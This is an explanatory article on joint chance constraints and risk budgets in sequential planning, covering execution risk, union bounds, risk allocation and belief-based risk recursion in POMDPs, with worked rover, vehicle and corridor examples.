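# Joint risk budgets: bounding the probability of ever entering a set of unsafe states

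## What does it mean to bound the chance of ever entering an unsafe state?

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a system ever enters an unsafe state during a run. The designer fixes this limit, called the risk budget and written Δ, beforehand. The planner then collects as much reward as it can while keeping the probability at or below Δ. Such constraints suit tasks in which a single failure is very serious and no useful plan can rule failure out. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives the example of a planetary rover, which should limit its probability of driving near a cliff or hitting an obstacle. Control engineers also call these constraints "mission-wide". *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026)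 contrasts them with "stagewise" constraints, which limit the probability of a violation at the next step only.

### A rover, its belief and its policy

Suppose a rover has to reach a rock outcrop. It can take a short, direct route or a detour over ground that is certain to be firm. Based on pictures from orbit, there is a 0.3 probability that the short route crosses loose sand, and the rover cannot see from where it stands whether the sand is there.

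The simplest model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with a known probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent can be in. The horizon h is the number of steps over which the designer judges the policy. Khonji and Khalifa argue that a finite horizon is natural for many risky tasks, since an operator planning the next 24 hours has no use for reward that arrives later.

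An MDP would describe the rover if it had a perfect map. It has none, so the right model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent never sees the state and receives noisy observations instead. The model gains a set of observations and a probability O(o | a, s′) of each observation o after action a has led to state s′. The agent then works from a belief b, its probability distribution over the hidden state given everything it has done and observed. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, write the update after an action and an observation as

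b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state. Multiplying by the factor in front gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the rover has a camera that it can point at the short route before it sets off. If the sand is there, the camera reports "loose" with probability 0.8. If the ground is firm, it wrongly reports "loose" with probability 0.1. The probability that the sand is there and the camera reports "firm" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability that the ground is firm and the camera reports "firm" is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A "firm" report therefore lowers the belief in sand from 0.3 to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.087. A "loose" report raises it to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77.

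A policy for a POMDP has to say what to do after each possible report. Khonji and Khalifa represent it as a tree in which every observation opens a branch and every branch carries its own next action. (One can also define the policy as a function of the belief, as Moss and colleagues do. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs.)

### The unsafe set and execution risk

The designer marks some states as failures, and these form the unsafe set, U. For the rover, U contains the states in which it stands on loose ground. Moss and colleagues instead mark pairs of states and actions, so the same manoeuvre can count as a failure in one state but not in another. Khonji and Khalifa mark states, but note that a designer could instead attach a probability of failure to each move.

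Execution risk is the probability, from a given belief and under a given policy, of being in the unsafe set at any time from now to the horizon. The full planning problem is then:

maximise over π: E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ]

subject to: Pr( s₀ ∈ U or s₁ ∈ U or … or sₕ ∈ U | b₀, π ) ≤ Δ

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, b₀ is the initial belief, and E is the average over everything random (where the sand lies, what the camera detects, and how the wheels slip). The left side of the second line is the execution risk at the start. The constraint is joint because the word "or" combines all the steps into one event, whose probability has a single limit. A POMDP with this constraint is called a chance-constrained POMDP, or CC-POMDP.

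The rover receives a reward of 10 for reaching the outcrop by the short route, but only 4 by the detour, because it then arrives late in the day. Using the camera subtracts 1 from the reward. If the rover drives onto loose ground, it receives no reward for the outcrop on that run, even if it later frees itself.

| Plan | Expected reward | Execution risk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.30 |
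| Look, then drive straight only after a report of "firm" | 0.63 × 10 + 0.31 × 4 − 1 = 6.54 | 0.06 |
| Take the detour | 4 | 0 |

With Δ = 0.10, looking first is the best of the three plans. Driving straight earns more on average but exceeds the limit. The execution risk of looking first is 0.06 at the start of the run, before the camera has reported anything. It rises to 0.087 after a report of "firm" and falls to zero after a report of "loose", because the rover then takes the detour. The average of these two risks, weighted by the probability of each report, is 0.06.

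### One entry is enough

Under the constraint, every run is either a success or a failure. Three short runs of the rover show how this works, assuming its wheels can pull free of the sand.

| Ground under the rover at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Steps on loose ground | Does the run count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| firm, firm, firm, firm | 0 | no |
| firm, loose, firm, firm | 1 | yes |
| firm, loose, firm, loose | 2 | yes, once |

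If these runs were equally likely, the execution risk would be 2/3, since two runs in three enter the loose ground, and the average number of steps on loose ground would be 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the average count can never be smaller than the probability. The gap comes entirely from runs with more than one unsafe step.

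There are two ways to write this rule. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give each step the value 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not, then multiply the values along the run. The product is 0 if the run has any violations, no matter how many, so its average over all runs is the probability of staying safe throughout. Cordiano and colleagues add two yes-or-no variables to the state. One starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. The other equals 1 only at the step where that drop happens. Because a run has at most one first violation, the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to exactly the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

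The same sum applies to the small grid world in Khonji and Khalifa's paper. A robot can take a quick route past a fire, but at each of two points it slips into the fire with probability 0.1. The first slip contributes 0.1. The second can be a first failure only if the robot got past the earlier point, which has probability 0.9, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The execution risk is therefore 0.19. A budget of 0.2 allows the route, but a budget of 0.1 forbids it, even though neither slip alone exceeds 0.1.

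Whether a single entry into an unsafe state should make the whole run a failure depends on the application. Schmid and colleagues separate reversible violations, such as an office that warms to 26 °C in summer when the target is 23 °C, from irreversible ones, such as an airliner crash. The rule is plainly right for the crash, since nothing that happens afterward can make the run a success or a worse kind of failure. For the office, it seems odd to treat an afternoon of mild discomfort the same as a whole summer of it, and a limit on total time outside the acceptable temperature range would probably work better.

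A risk budget Δ, such as 1%, is incomplete without a horizon, the number of steps it covers. A rover that runs the same small risk every day will almost surely fail if it drives forever, so no budget below 1 can hold over an endless mission. Cordiano and colleagues show that over an infinite horizon, the probability that the first violation comes at step t must shrink towards zero fast enough that the sum over all steps stays within the budget. This can happen even when individual disturbances have no upper limit, for instance if the controller steadily draws the system towards a point well inside the safe region.

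### Why state a budget and not a penalty?

The older approach is to keep one reward function and subtract a chosen penalty M from the reward of every run in which the rover enters the sand. The planner then maximises the expected reward, which is 7 − 0.3M for driving straight, 6.54 − 0.06M for looking first, and 4 for the detour. If M is below about 1.9, the planner drives straight and fails in 30% of runs. Between 1.9 and about 42, it looks first and fails in 6%. Above 42, it takes the detour.

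So the penalty does determine a failure rate, but the designer learns that rate only after solving the problem. The failure rate for a given penalty also shifts when other parts of the model change. Suppose dust slows the camera, so each look reduces the reward by 2 instead of 1. The penalty at which the planner stops driving straight then rises from 1.9 to about 6.1. A penalty of 5, which used to hold failures to 6%, now yields 30%, even though the safety part of the reward is unchanged. Under a risk budget of 0.10, the rover still looks first.

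The main argument for a risk budget in the literature is that risk is hard to control with negative rewards. Khonji and Khalifa write that negative rewards can produce plans that take far too much risk or far too little, that tuning them by hand burdens the designer, and that testing every scenario is hard. Moss and colleagues add that industries such as aviation and finance often already state their requirements as a target failure probability, which the planner can use directly.

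A risk budget also has drawbacks. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022), which deals with budgets on expected cost, acknowledges that problems with hard limits are often harder to solve than problems with one weighted reward. A budget can also be impossible to meet, if every available plan carries more risk than Δ, whereas a penalty always leaves the planner with some best plan. And a small change in the budget can greatly reduce the expected reward. Lowering the rover's budget from 0.06 to 0.059 rules out all of the three plans above except the detour, so expected reward drops from 6.54 to 4 in exchange for a limit on risk that is only a tenth of a percentage point lower. A designer who could say what a lost rover is worth might reasonably prefer the penalty, but in practice few can, which is a large part of the budget's appeal.

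The two approaches use more similar algorithms than their formulations suggest. Cordiano and colleagues solve their constrained problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty term and adjusting its weight step by step until the solution meets the risk budget. This method still depends on finding the right penalty weight, but the solver does the search.

### From production planning to hidden states

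The idea began in operations research. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) traces the first chance-constrained program to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1958. A year later, *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the method as a tool for "temporal planning under uncertainty" and illustrated it with an industrial example, so the subject included sequential decisions from the start. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) explains that the method permits violations of a constraint up to a stated probability.

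When a problem has several constraints, we can either give each one its own permitted probability of violation or require all of them to hold together with a single high probability. Miller and Wagner studied the joint version in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), which restricts the joint probability of a random event with many parts. Geng and Xie note that the joint form can express more and that the individual form is easier to handle. The same choice applies to planning over time if each constraint is "the state is safe at step t".

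*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a 1981 critique in *Management Science*, compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, which models the corrective action that follows a bad outcome and the cost of that action. The critique called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied them with the necessary care. The objection is strongest where a violation can be repaired at a known cost, because a limit on probability alone ignores that cost. It seems weaker for a rover stuck in sand on another planet, where there may be no corrective action to model.

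According to Wachi and colleagues, most of the later work on joint constraints over time was in control theory. That work usually used the union bound, which replaces the probability of any failure with the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. Reinforcement learning researchers separately reached a similar definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) considered MDPs with "fatal states" and defined risk as the probability of entering one. At the time, risk in that field more often meant the variance of the total reward. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), Geibel and Wysotzki looked for good policies whose probability of entering an "error state" stays below a user-set threshold.

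Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, extended the constraint to problems with hidden states. They derived execution risk systematically for POMDPs, arguing that earlier work on constrained POMDPs had handled chance constraints less well, and gave a search algorithm for the resulting CC-POMDP. Williams had come to the problem from control, having written a 2013 paper with Ono and Blackmore on planning for continuous systems "under bounded risk". Khonji and Khalifa still described research on the partially observable case as less mature in 2023, and the 2026 methods of Cordiano and colleagues and of Schmid and colleagues assume that the controller can observe the state.

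## How does a joint bound differ from separate thresholds?

Designers can limit risk with a joint chance constraint, but they also commonly limit the probability of being unsafe at each step, give each kind of failure its own limit, or limit the average total of some cost, such as the number of steps spent in unsafe states. A plan can satisfy one of these constraints and badly violate another.

| Requirement | In symbols | What the designer sets |
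|---|---|---|
| Joint bound | Pr(s₀ ∈ U or … or sₕ ∈ U) ≤ Δ | one probability for the whole run |
| Per-step thresholds | Pr(sₜ ∈ U) ≤ δₜ for every step t | one probability per step |
| A threshold for each kind of failure | Pr(s₀ ∈ Uᵢ or … or sₕ ∈ Uᵢ) ≤ Δᵢ for every kind i | one probability per kind |
| Expected-cost constraint | E[c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ ξ | one average amount of cost |

Uᵢ is the set of states that count as a failure of kind i, and c is a cost between 0 and 1. If c is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the last row limits the expected number of visits to the unsafe set. Wachi and colleagues define the joint, per-step and expected-cost versions, among others, and work out how they relate. The thresholds for each kind of failure are an example of what Geng and Xie call individual chance constraints.

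### Which requirement implies which?

A joint bound of Δ implies a threshold of Δ at every step, because being unsafe at step 7 is one way of being unsafe at some step. For the same reason, it implies a threshold of Δ for every kind of failure. To guarantee the joint bound using separate thresholds, the designer needs smaller thresholds that add up to at most Δ.

A limit on expected visits also guarantees a joint bound with the same number. Wachi and colleagues prove this with one inequality and one equality:

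Pr(s₁ ∈ U or … or sₕ ∈ U) ≤ Pr(s₁ ∈ U) + … + Pr(sₕ ∈ U) = E[number of steps in U]

The inequality is the union bound (Boole's inequality): the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The equality holds because the average of a variable that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere is the probability of being in an unsafe state.

The proof of the guarantee holds only if every visit counts in full, but reinforcement learning algorithms often discount later visits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a visit at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a visit. A plan that is certain to fail at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.4.

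The survey also shows that an expected-cost constraint can be written as per-step constraints, so it treats the per-step form as more general. This result is of limited use to a designer, who can't know the thresholds before choosing a policy. In the proof, each step's threshold is the average budget remaining at that step, which depends on the policy.

### How much total risk do per-step thresholds allow?

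Suppose a rover has to keep its probability of being on loose ground at or below 0.1% at each of 100 steps. Even if the probability is exactly 0.1% at every step, the rover's total risk of ever being on loose ground could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

| How failures at different steps are related | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| No run ever fails at more than one step | 10% |
| Failures are independent | 9.5% |
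| The runs that fail at one step fail at all of them | 0.1% |

All three cases meet the thresholds exactly, yet their total risks differ by up to a factor of 100. To guarantee a joint bound of 1% without knowing which case applies, the designer would have to divide the budget among the steps. An even split leaves 0.01% per step. If failures are independent, the rover's total risk is then 0.995%, which uses nearly the whole budget. If the same runs fail at every step, its total risk is only 0.01%, a hundredth of the allowed risk.

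A rover that falls off a cliff and stays at the bottom is an example of the third case. If the model keeps the wreck in the unsafe set, every failed run is still unsafe at the last step, so the probability of being unsafe at that step equals the probability of ever having failed. A threshold of 0.1% at the last step is then also a joint bound of 0.1%. The two requirements differ only when the agent can leave the unsafe set, or when the model removes the agent from that set after a failure.

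### Two plans that expected visits rank the wrong way round

Expected visits take account of how long a run stays unsafe, which a joint bound ignores. Compare two plans:

| Plan | Probability of entering U | Steps spent there | Expected visits | Meets a limit of 0.4 visits? | Meets a joint budget of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 | yes | no |

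The limit on visits makes sense if the unsafe set is a patch of ground with strong radiation and damage builds up with exposure, because plan B gives the lower average dose. But if a single entry can destroy the rover, plan B is six times as dangerous as plan A, so using that limit leads to the wrong plan.

The designer could use expected visits as a cautious substitute for the joint budget by lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.1. This would be safe, but in this case it would leave the planner with no plan to choose. It would correctly rule out plan B, but it would also rule out plan A, whose true risk is only half the budget.

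### Why do planners use the union bound anyway?

Separate thresholds are much easier to compute with. Suppose the rover drives along a cliff and its sideways position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The probability of being over the edge at a given step then depends only on the rover's planned distance from the edge. At 2.33 metres it is 1%, at 3.09 metres 0.1%, and at 3.72 metres 0.01%. The planner can therefore remove probabilities from the problem by replacing each threshold with a minimum distance from the edge.

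The joint probability is harder to compute because it depends on how the errors at all 100 steps vary together, which requires integrating over all of them at once. Geng and Xie note that computing such integrals is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They suggest that a single constraint with normally distributed errors might be the only case of chance-constrained optimisation that is easy to solve.

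Constraining the largest violation combines several constraints into one exactly, because if the worst constraint holds, all of them do. Geng and Xie warn, however, that taking the maximum can destroy the structure that made the original constraints manageable. Another approximation draws an ellipsoid around the planned state that contains, say, 99% of the possible outcomes, and requires the whole ellipsoid to lie inside the safe region. According to *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019), this is generally more conservative than the union bound. For example, suppose a robot stands in a square room and its position errors in the two directions are independent and equally large. The ellipsoid method keeps it at least 3.03 standard deviations from every wall. The union bound gives each wall a quarter of the 1% budget,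 which requires only 2.81. The ellipsoid method requires more distance because it counts every outcome outside the ellipse as a failure, including the many that are nowhere near a wall.

So the union bound can be close to exact. It overestimates the risk when a run can contain several failures, because the sum counts that run once for each failure. Suppose two power lines each have a 1% probability of overloading, and both overload together with probability 0.8% because the same surge of wind power loads both. The probability that at least one overloads is 1% + 1% − 0.8% = 1.2%, but the union bound gives 2%. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) deals with problems of this type, in which a grid operator chooses the output of power stations subject to the limits of the network. It points out that the union bound ignores the probability of simultaneous violations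 and so stays conservative however well one divides the budget. An improved version of the inequality includes an estimate of this overlap.

Over time, overlap is the normal case. A rover that drifts too close to the edge is usually still too close a moment later. If the planner divides the same hour into steps one tenth as long, an excursion that used to cover one step now covers about ten. The sum of the per-step probabilities grows about tenfold, though the rover is hardly more likely to fall. In the cliff example, if the position error were the same at every step, a distance of 2.33 metres would keep the total risk at 1%. An even split of the budget over 100 steps demands 3.72 metres, which might close off a narrow passage altogether. (A hazard whose location the agent cannot see links the steps in much the same way.)

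Adding up the risk at each step overstates the total risk over long horizons, even when failures are independent. At 0.1% per step, the sum reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, when the true probability of a failure is 63%. After 2,000 steps the sum is 200%, which is useless as a bound. A planner with a small budget never reaches sums this large, but its thresholds shrink as the horizon grows, which pushes the plan further from the unsafe states. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) also describes the approximation as known to be conservative, especially over long horizons.

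### Sharing the budget unevenly

An even split also gives risk budget to steps that don't need it, but this fault is easier to fix. Suppose the rover passes the cliff at only 5 of its 100 steps and is on open ground for the rest. With 0.01% at every step, 95% of the budget goes to steps where nothing can go wrong. If the planner moved the whole budget to the five dangerous steps, each could have 0.2%, and the rover could pass 2.88 metres from the edge instead of 3.72.

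*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2013), by Ono, Williams and Blackmore, calls this risk allocation, by analogy with dividing up a scarce resource, and credits the concept to 2008 work by Ono and Williams. The planner gives each constraint its own limit δᵢ, requires the limits to sum to at most Δ, and chooses the limits together with the plan. Any allocation within this total guarantees the joint bound, so the planner can look for the one that minimizes the planning objective. Geng and Xie say that good individual limits are usually difficult to find.

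Iterative risk allocation searches for them by solving a series of easier problems. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) uses a version of the method with these steps:

1. Fix the risk limit of every constraint and find the best plan under those limits.
2. Check which constraints are active, meaning that the plan runs right up against them.
3. Take some of the risk away from the inactive constraints and give it to the active ones. A shrinkage rate between 0 and 1 controls how much moves.
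4. Solve the problem again, and stop when the cost of the plan no longer changes noticeably.

In the rover example, suppose each round moves half of the unused risk to the five steps near the cliff. At the start, those steps have 0.01% each, while the other 95 steps share 0.95% and use almost none of it. After one round, each step near the cliff has 0.105%, and the required distance falls from 3.72 to 3.08 metres. After two rounds it is 2.96 metres, and further rounds bring it towards 2.88. The plan should not get worse from one round to the next as long as the inactive constraints keep the risk they use, because the old plan then remains allowed after every reallocation.

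*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) tested how much of the budget this recovers. Covariance steering is a form of control that shapes the spread of a system's possible states as well as their average. With a total budget of 0.03, the true probability of failure came very close to 0.03 under iterative risk allocation, but not under an even split. Few runs in that example can have failed more than once, since the union bound would otherwise have left a visible gap between the budget and the true probability. This is compatible with the power-grid result above, because reallocation recovers risk that the planner assigned to the wrong constraints but not risk that the sum counts twice.

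This approach is still used in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), which replaces its joint constraint with individual ones whose limits must add up to no more than the total. Model predictive control plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again, so it needs constraints that a computer can handle quickly.

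### The additive bound in dynamic programming

In risk allocation, the planner must choose a limit for every step. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) avoids this. As Wachi and colleagues describe it, the method limits the expected number of visits to the unsafe set instead of the joint probability. Any split of that total among the steps is then allowed.

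The replacement lets the planner use dynamic programming, which starts at the last step, finds the best action in every state, and then moves back one step at a time. This works if the objective over the remaining steps depends only on the current state. A joint constraint breaks this condition because an entry into the unsafe set matters only if the run has been safe so far, and the current state may not show whether it has. The expected number of visits is a sum over steps, so it meets the condition. The planner can then adjust a penalty on unsafe steps until the expected number of visits fits the budget, much as Cordiano and colleagues do.

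Limiting expected visits to the unsafe set is more conservative the longer failed runs stay there. If every failed run spends ten steps in the unsafe set, a budget of 0.01 expected visits per run allows a failure probability of only 0.1%. If runs end at their first failure, each can contain only one visit, so the bound is exact. Schmid et al. (2023) avoid the approximation by adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far.

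### A tighter approximation for collision avoidance

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) compares different kinds of threshold in the same traffic problem. A self-driving tractor-trailer and a human-driven lorry approach a crossing with no traffic rules. Both are 15 metres from it and moving at 20 km/h. At each step the human either brakes or keeps going, with probabilities that depend on where the vehicles are. The planner builds a tree of all possible sequences of decisions over seven steps and chooses an action for every node.

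The paper compares three types of constraint, each with a limit of 5%. The joint constraint applies the limit to the whole tree. The stage-based constraint applies it to each time step separately. The node-based constraint applies it separately to what may happen after each node, given that the vehicles have reached that node.

For the joint version, Börve and colleagues use the union bound, so they limit the expected number of violations. That number jumps whenever the vehicles come too close at some node, and standard optimisation software needs functions without jumps. An earlier method smooths the jump into an S-shaped curve, but this also counts near misses as partial violations, which makes the planner too careful. The new method applies risk allocation to the branches of a tree instead of time steps, giving each node its own share of the 5%. The plan may violate the safety distance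 at a node only if that node's share is at least the probability of reaching it.

The simulations used the correct model of the human driver and carried out each plan without replanning. A run counted as a collision if the vehicles came within a safety margin of about 0.6 metres. The results over 10,000 runs were:

| Constraint and method | Self-driving lorry crosses first | Runs with a collision | Expected violations per run | Cost (relative to avoiding every possible collision) |
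|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision allowed under any behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Joint, S-shaped curve | 47.05% | 0.00% | 0.00003 | 0.83 |
| Joint, new method | 47.57% | 1.72% | 0.0499 | 0.71 |
| Stage-based, new method | 49.96% | 4.94% | 0.162 | 0.64 |
| Node-based, new method | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.01 |

The word "tight" in the paper's title fits the expected violations better than the probability of a collision. Under the new method, the planner uses almost all of the 0.05 expected violations it is allowed, whereas under the S-shaped curve it used almost none. But the true probability of a collision is 1.72%, about a third of the limit, because each run with a collision contained about three violations on average and the union bound counted all of them. The method removes the loss from smoothing but not the loss from the union bound.

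The stage-based version comes closest to the 5% limit and has the lowest cost, partly by luck. Limits of 5% at each of seven steps guarantee only that the total stays below 35%. The total was 4.94% here because the same runs were in violation at several steps in a row. In a different crossing, with the violations spread over different runs, the same thresholds could have allowed several times as many collisions.

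The node-based version did no better than forbidding collisions altogether. Börve and colleagues explain that it never multiplies probabilities from the start of the tree, so it doesn't account for the probability of a whole sequence of decisions. At the first step, the human driver is equally likely to brake or keep going, so neither branch falls below 5% by itself. Only a sequence of several decisions is that unlikely.

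A second test suggests that the choice of constraint can matter less when the planner keeps replanning. In 100 simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the new method succeeded in 78 runs with the joint version, 77 with the stage-based version and 81 with the node-based version. No run had a collision.

### One budget for several kinds of failure

*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) applies a joint bound to a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. The rover visits scientific targets, some of them in permanent shadow, and then must reach a place where it can hibernate and recharge. The mission fails if the rover ends outside the safe region, runs past the time limit, or has too little energy left to survive. These failures share one risk budget of 2%.

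A common budget makes sense because the failures have a common cause. The study assumes an average of one random fault for every 5 kilometres driven, and each fault stops the rover for ten hours. A fault in the shade can make the rover both miss its period of sunlight and drain its battery. With a separate threshold for each kind of failure, the designer would have to divide the 2% between them, and an even split would allow about 0.67% each. A run that failed in two ways would count against two thresholds.

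In the study's main test, the rover had five targets in Cabeus Crater. A planner that ignored faults produced a 7.5-kilometre route on which the probability of failure reached 23% near the first target. The risk-bounded plan kept that probability at or below 1.7%, but its route was about half a kilometre longer and took roughly two more hours.

Lamarre and colleagues then compared their planner with the 2015 dynamic programming algorithm over 10,000 simulated missions:

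| Planner | Average reward | Missions that failed | Time to the first solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamarre and colleagues | 2.77 | 1.5% | about half an hour |
| Dynamic programming (2015) | 2.79 | 0.8% | about two hours |

The reward is roughly the number of targets visited. Both planners stay within the 2% risk budget, and the older one uses less than half of it. The study does not isolate how much the union bound contributes to this caution. Lamarre and colleagues trace part of it to the way the algorithm converts continuous time and energy into a grid, which rounds towards more dangerous values. Their simulated missions also end at the first failure, and if the dynamic program treats failure in the same way, the additive bound does not double-count any risk. Leaving budget unused did not reduce the reward here, as the older planner earned slightly more than the newer one. The newer planner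 is faster because it searches only the fault-free route and a precomputed escape plan from each point at which a fault might occur, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

A single budget suits a mission less well when its failures differ in seriousness. A 2% limit allows 2% of rovers to be lost forever, or 2% to arrive an hour late. A designer can instead set one joint budget for losing the rover and a looser one for delays, each covering the whole run. The formulation of Ono, Williams and Blackmore allows several joint constraints of this kind.

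### When the run has no end

The case for per-step thresholds is strongest when a system runs indefinitely. If its risk never goes away, as with the rover that drives forever, it cannot meet any joint budget below 100%. At a risk of 0.1% per step, its chance of still being safe falls below one half after 693 steps. In the 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues give this as the reason per-step limits are so popular in model predictive control.

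A system can meet a per-step threshold indefinitely, so it is a meaningful standard for systems with no planned end, such as office heating. If the probability that an office is too warm in any given hour is limited to 0.1%, the office will be too warm for at most about nine hours a year on average. This is an average over possible runs, so a landlord with a thousand offices would meet the limit even if one office were too warm all year and the others never were.

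Applying a joint bound to one day at a time limits each day's risk but not the risk of the whole operation. A system that has a 1% chance of failing each day it is still running has a 97% chance of failing within a year. Schmid and colleagues argue that, for tasks with a definite end, a guarantee on the whole run is generally more meaningful than one on each step. That seems right for a rover with a return date and for anything else that can fail only once.

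## How is the risk computed when the state is hidden?

A planner can compute execution risk one step at a time, by adding the risk at the present step to the risk that remains if the agent gets through that step safely. When the agent can't see the state, getting through a step safely is evidence about what the state is, and the total will be wrong if the planner doesn't account for it.

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor that is bad with probability 0.1. In a bad corridor, the robot strikes the wall with probability 0.5 at each step, independently of earlier steps. In a good corridor, it never strikes the wall. The robot can't see which kind of corridor it is in, and a single strike makes the run a failure. Over two steps in a bad corridor, the robot avoids the wall with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it fails with probability 0.75. The true risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.

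Looked at separately, each step has a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Adding the two steps gives 0.10, and treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Both errors grow quickly with the length of the corridor:

| Steps | True risk | Steps treated as independent | Sum of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.0975 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.226 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.401 | 0.50 |

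With a risk budget of 0.1, the robot may drive down a corridor of any length, because its total probability of failure can't exceed the probability that the corridor is bad, which is within the budget. A planner that treated the steps as independent would allow only two steps.

### What surviving a step reveals

Before the robot moves, its belief that the corridor is bad is 0.1. The probability that the corridor is bad and the first step is safe is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability that the corridor is good and the first step is safe is 0.9. Given a safe first step, the belief in a bad corridor therefore falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.0526. The risk of the second step is half of that, 0.0263, and the total comes out right:

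0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0263 = 0.075

If the planner had kept the old belief of 0.1, the same sum would have been 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. This is the figure for independent steps, so the independence error comes from using the right formula with the wrong belief. (Moss and colleagues' ConstrainedZero also combines present and later risk as if they were independent.)

In the corridor, ignoring survival makes the planner too careful, but it can also make the planner underestimate the risk, so it is not a safe approximation. Suppose a robot has to cross two floor tiles, one of which hides a pit, and each is equally likely to be the one. The robot is certain to fall. If the planner uses the original belief for both tiles, it computes a risk of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it updates the belief after the robot survives the first tile, the pit must be under the second, and it computes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1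 = 1.

### The recursion over beliefs

The formula is simplest when the agent can see the state. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, give each state s a probability of failure f(s) and prove that

ER(s) = f(s) + (1 − f(s)) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) ER(s′)

where ER is the execution risk and a is the action that the policy takes in s. If the designer simply marks states as safe or unsafe, f(s) is 0 or 1. The execution risk is then 1 in an unsafe state, and in a safe state it is the average execution risk of the states that may come next. Survival adds no information here, because the agent already knows the current state and the future depends on nothing else.

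Santana and colleagues derived the version for hidden states in 2016. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, restate it in terms of "safe" prior and posterior beliefs, meaning beliefs before and after an observation that both assume no earlier failure. For a belief b and an action a, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Add up the belief in all unsafe states. This is the immediate risk, f(b).
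2. Set the belief in those states to zero and divide the rest by 1 − f(b), so that it adds up to 1 again. The result is the safe belief, b_safe.
3. Move the safe belief one step forward: p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b_safe(s).
4. For each observation o, compute its probability given that the agent has been safe: P_safe(o) = Σₛ′ O(o | a, s′) p(s′).
5. Update on that observation: bₒ(s′) = O(o | a, s′) p(s′) / P_safe(o).

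The execution risk is then

ER(b) = f(b) + (1 − f(b)) × Σₒ P_safe(o) ER(bₒ)

At the horizon there is no later risk, so ER(b) = f(b). The new belief bₒ is conditioned on all earlier states being safe, but it can still contain unsafe states that the agent may have just entered. The next round measures and removes them.

The recursion follows from splitting the risk into two cases. Either the agent is unsafe now, or it is safe now and becomes unsafe later. The probability of the second case is the probability that the agent is safe now, times the probability that it fails later given that it is safe now. Splitting that last probability by the next observation gives the sum over o. Everything inside the sum is conditional on the agent being safe now, so the planner has to use P_safe(o) rather than the ordinary probability of the observation.

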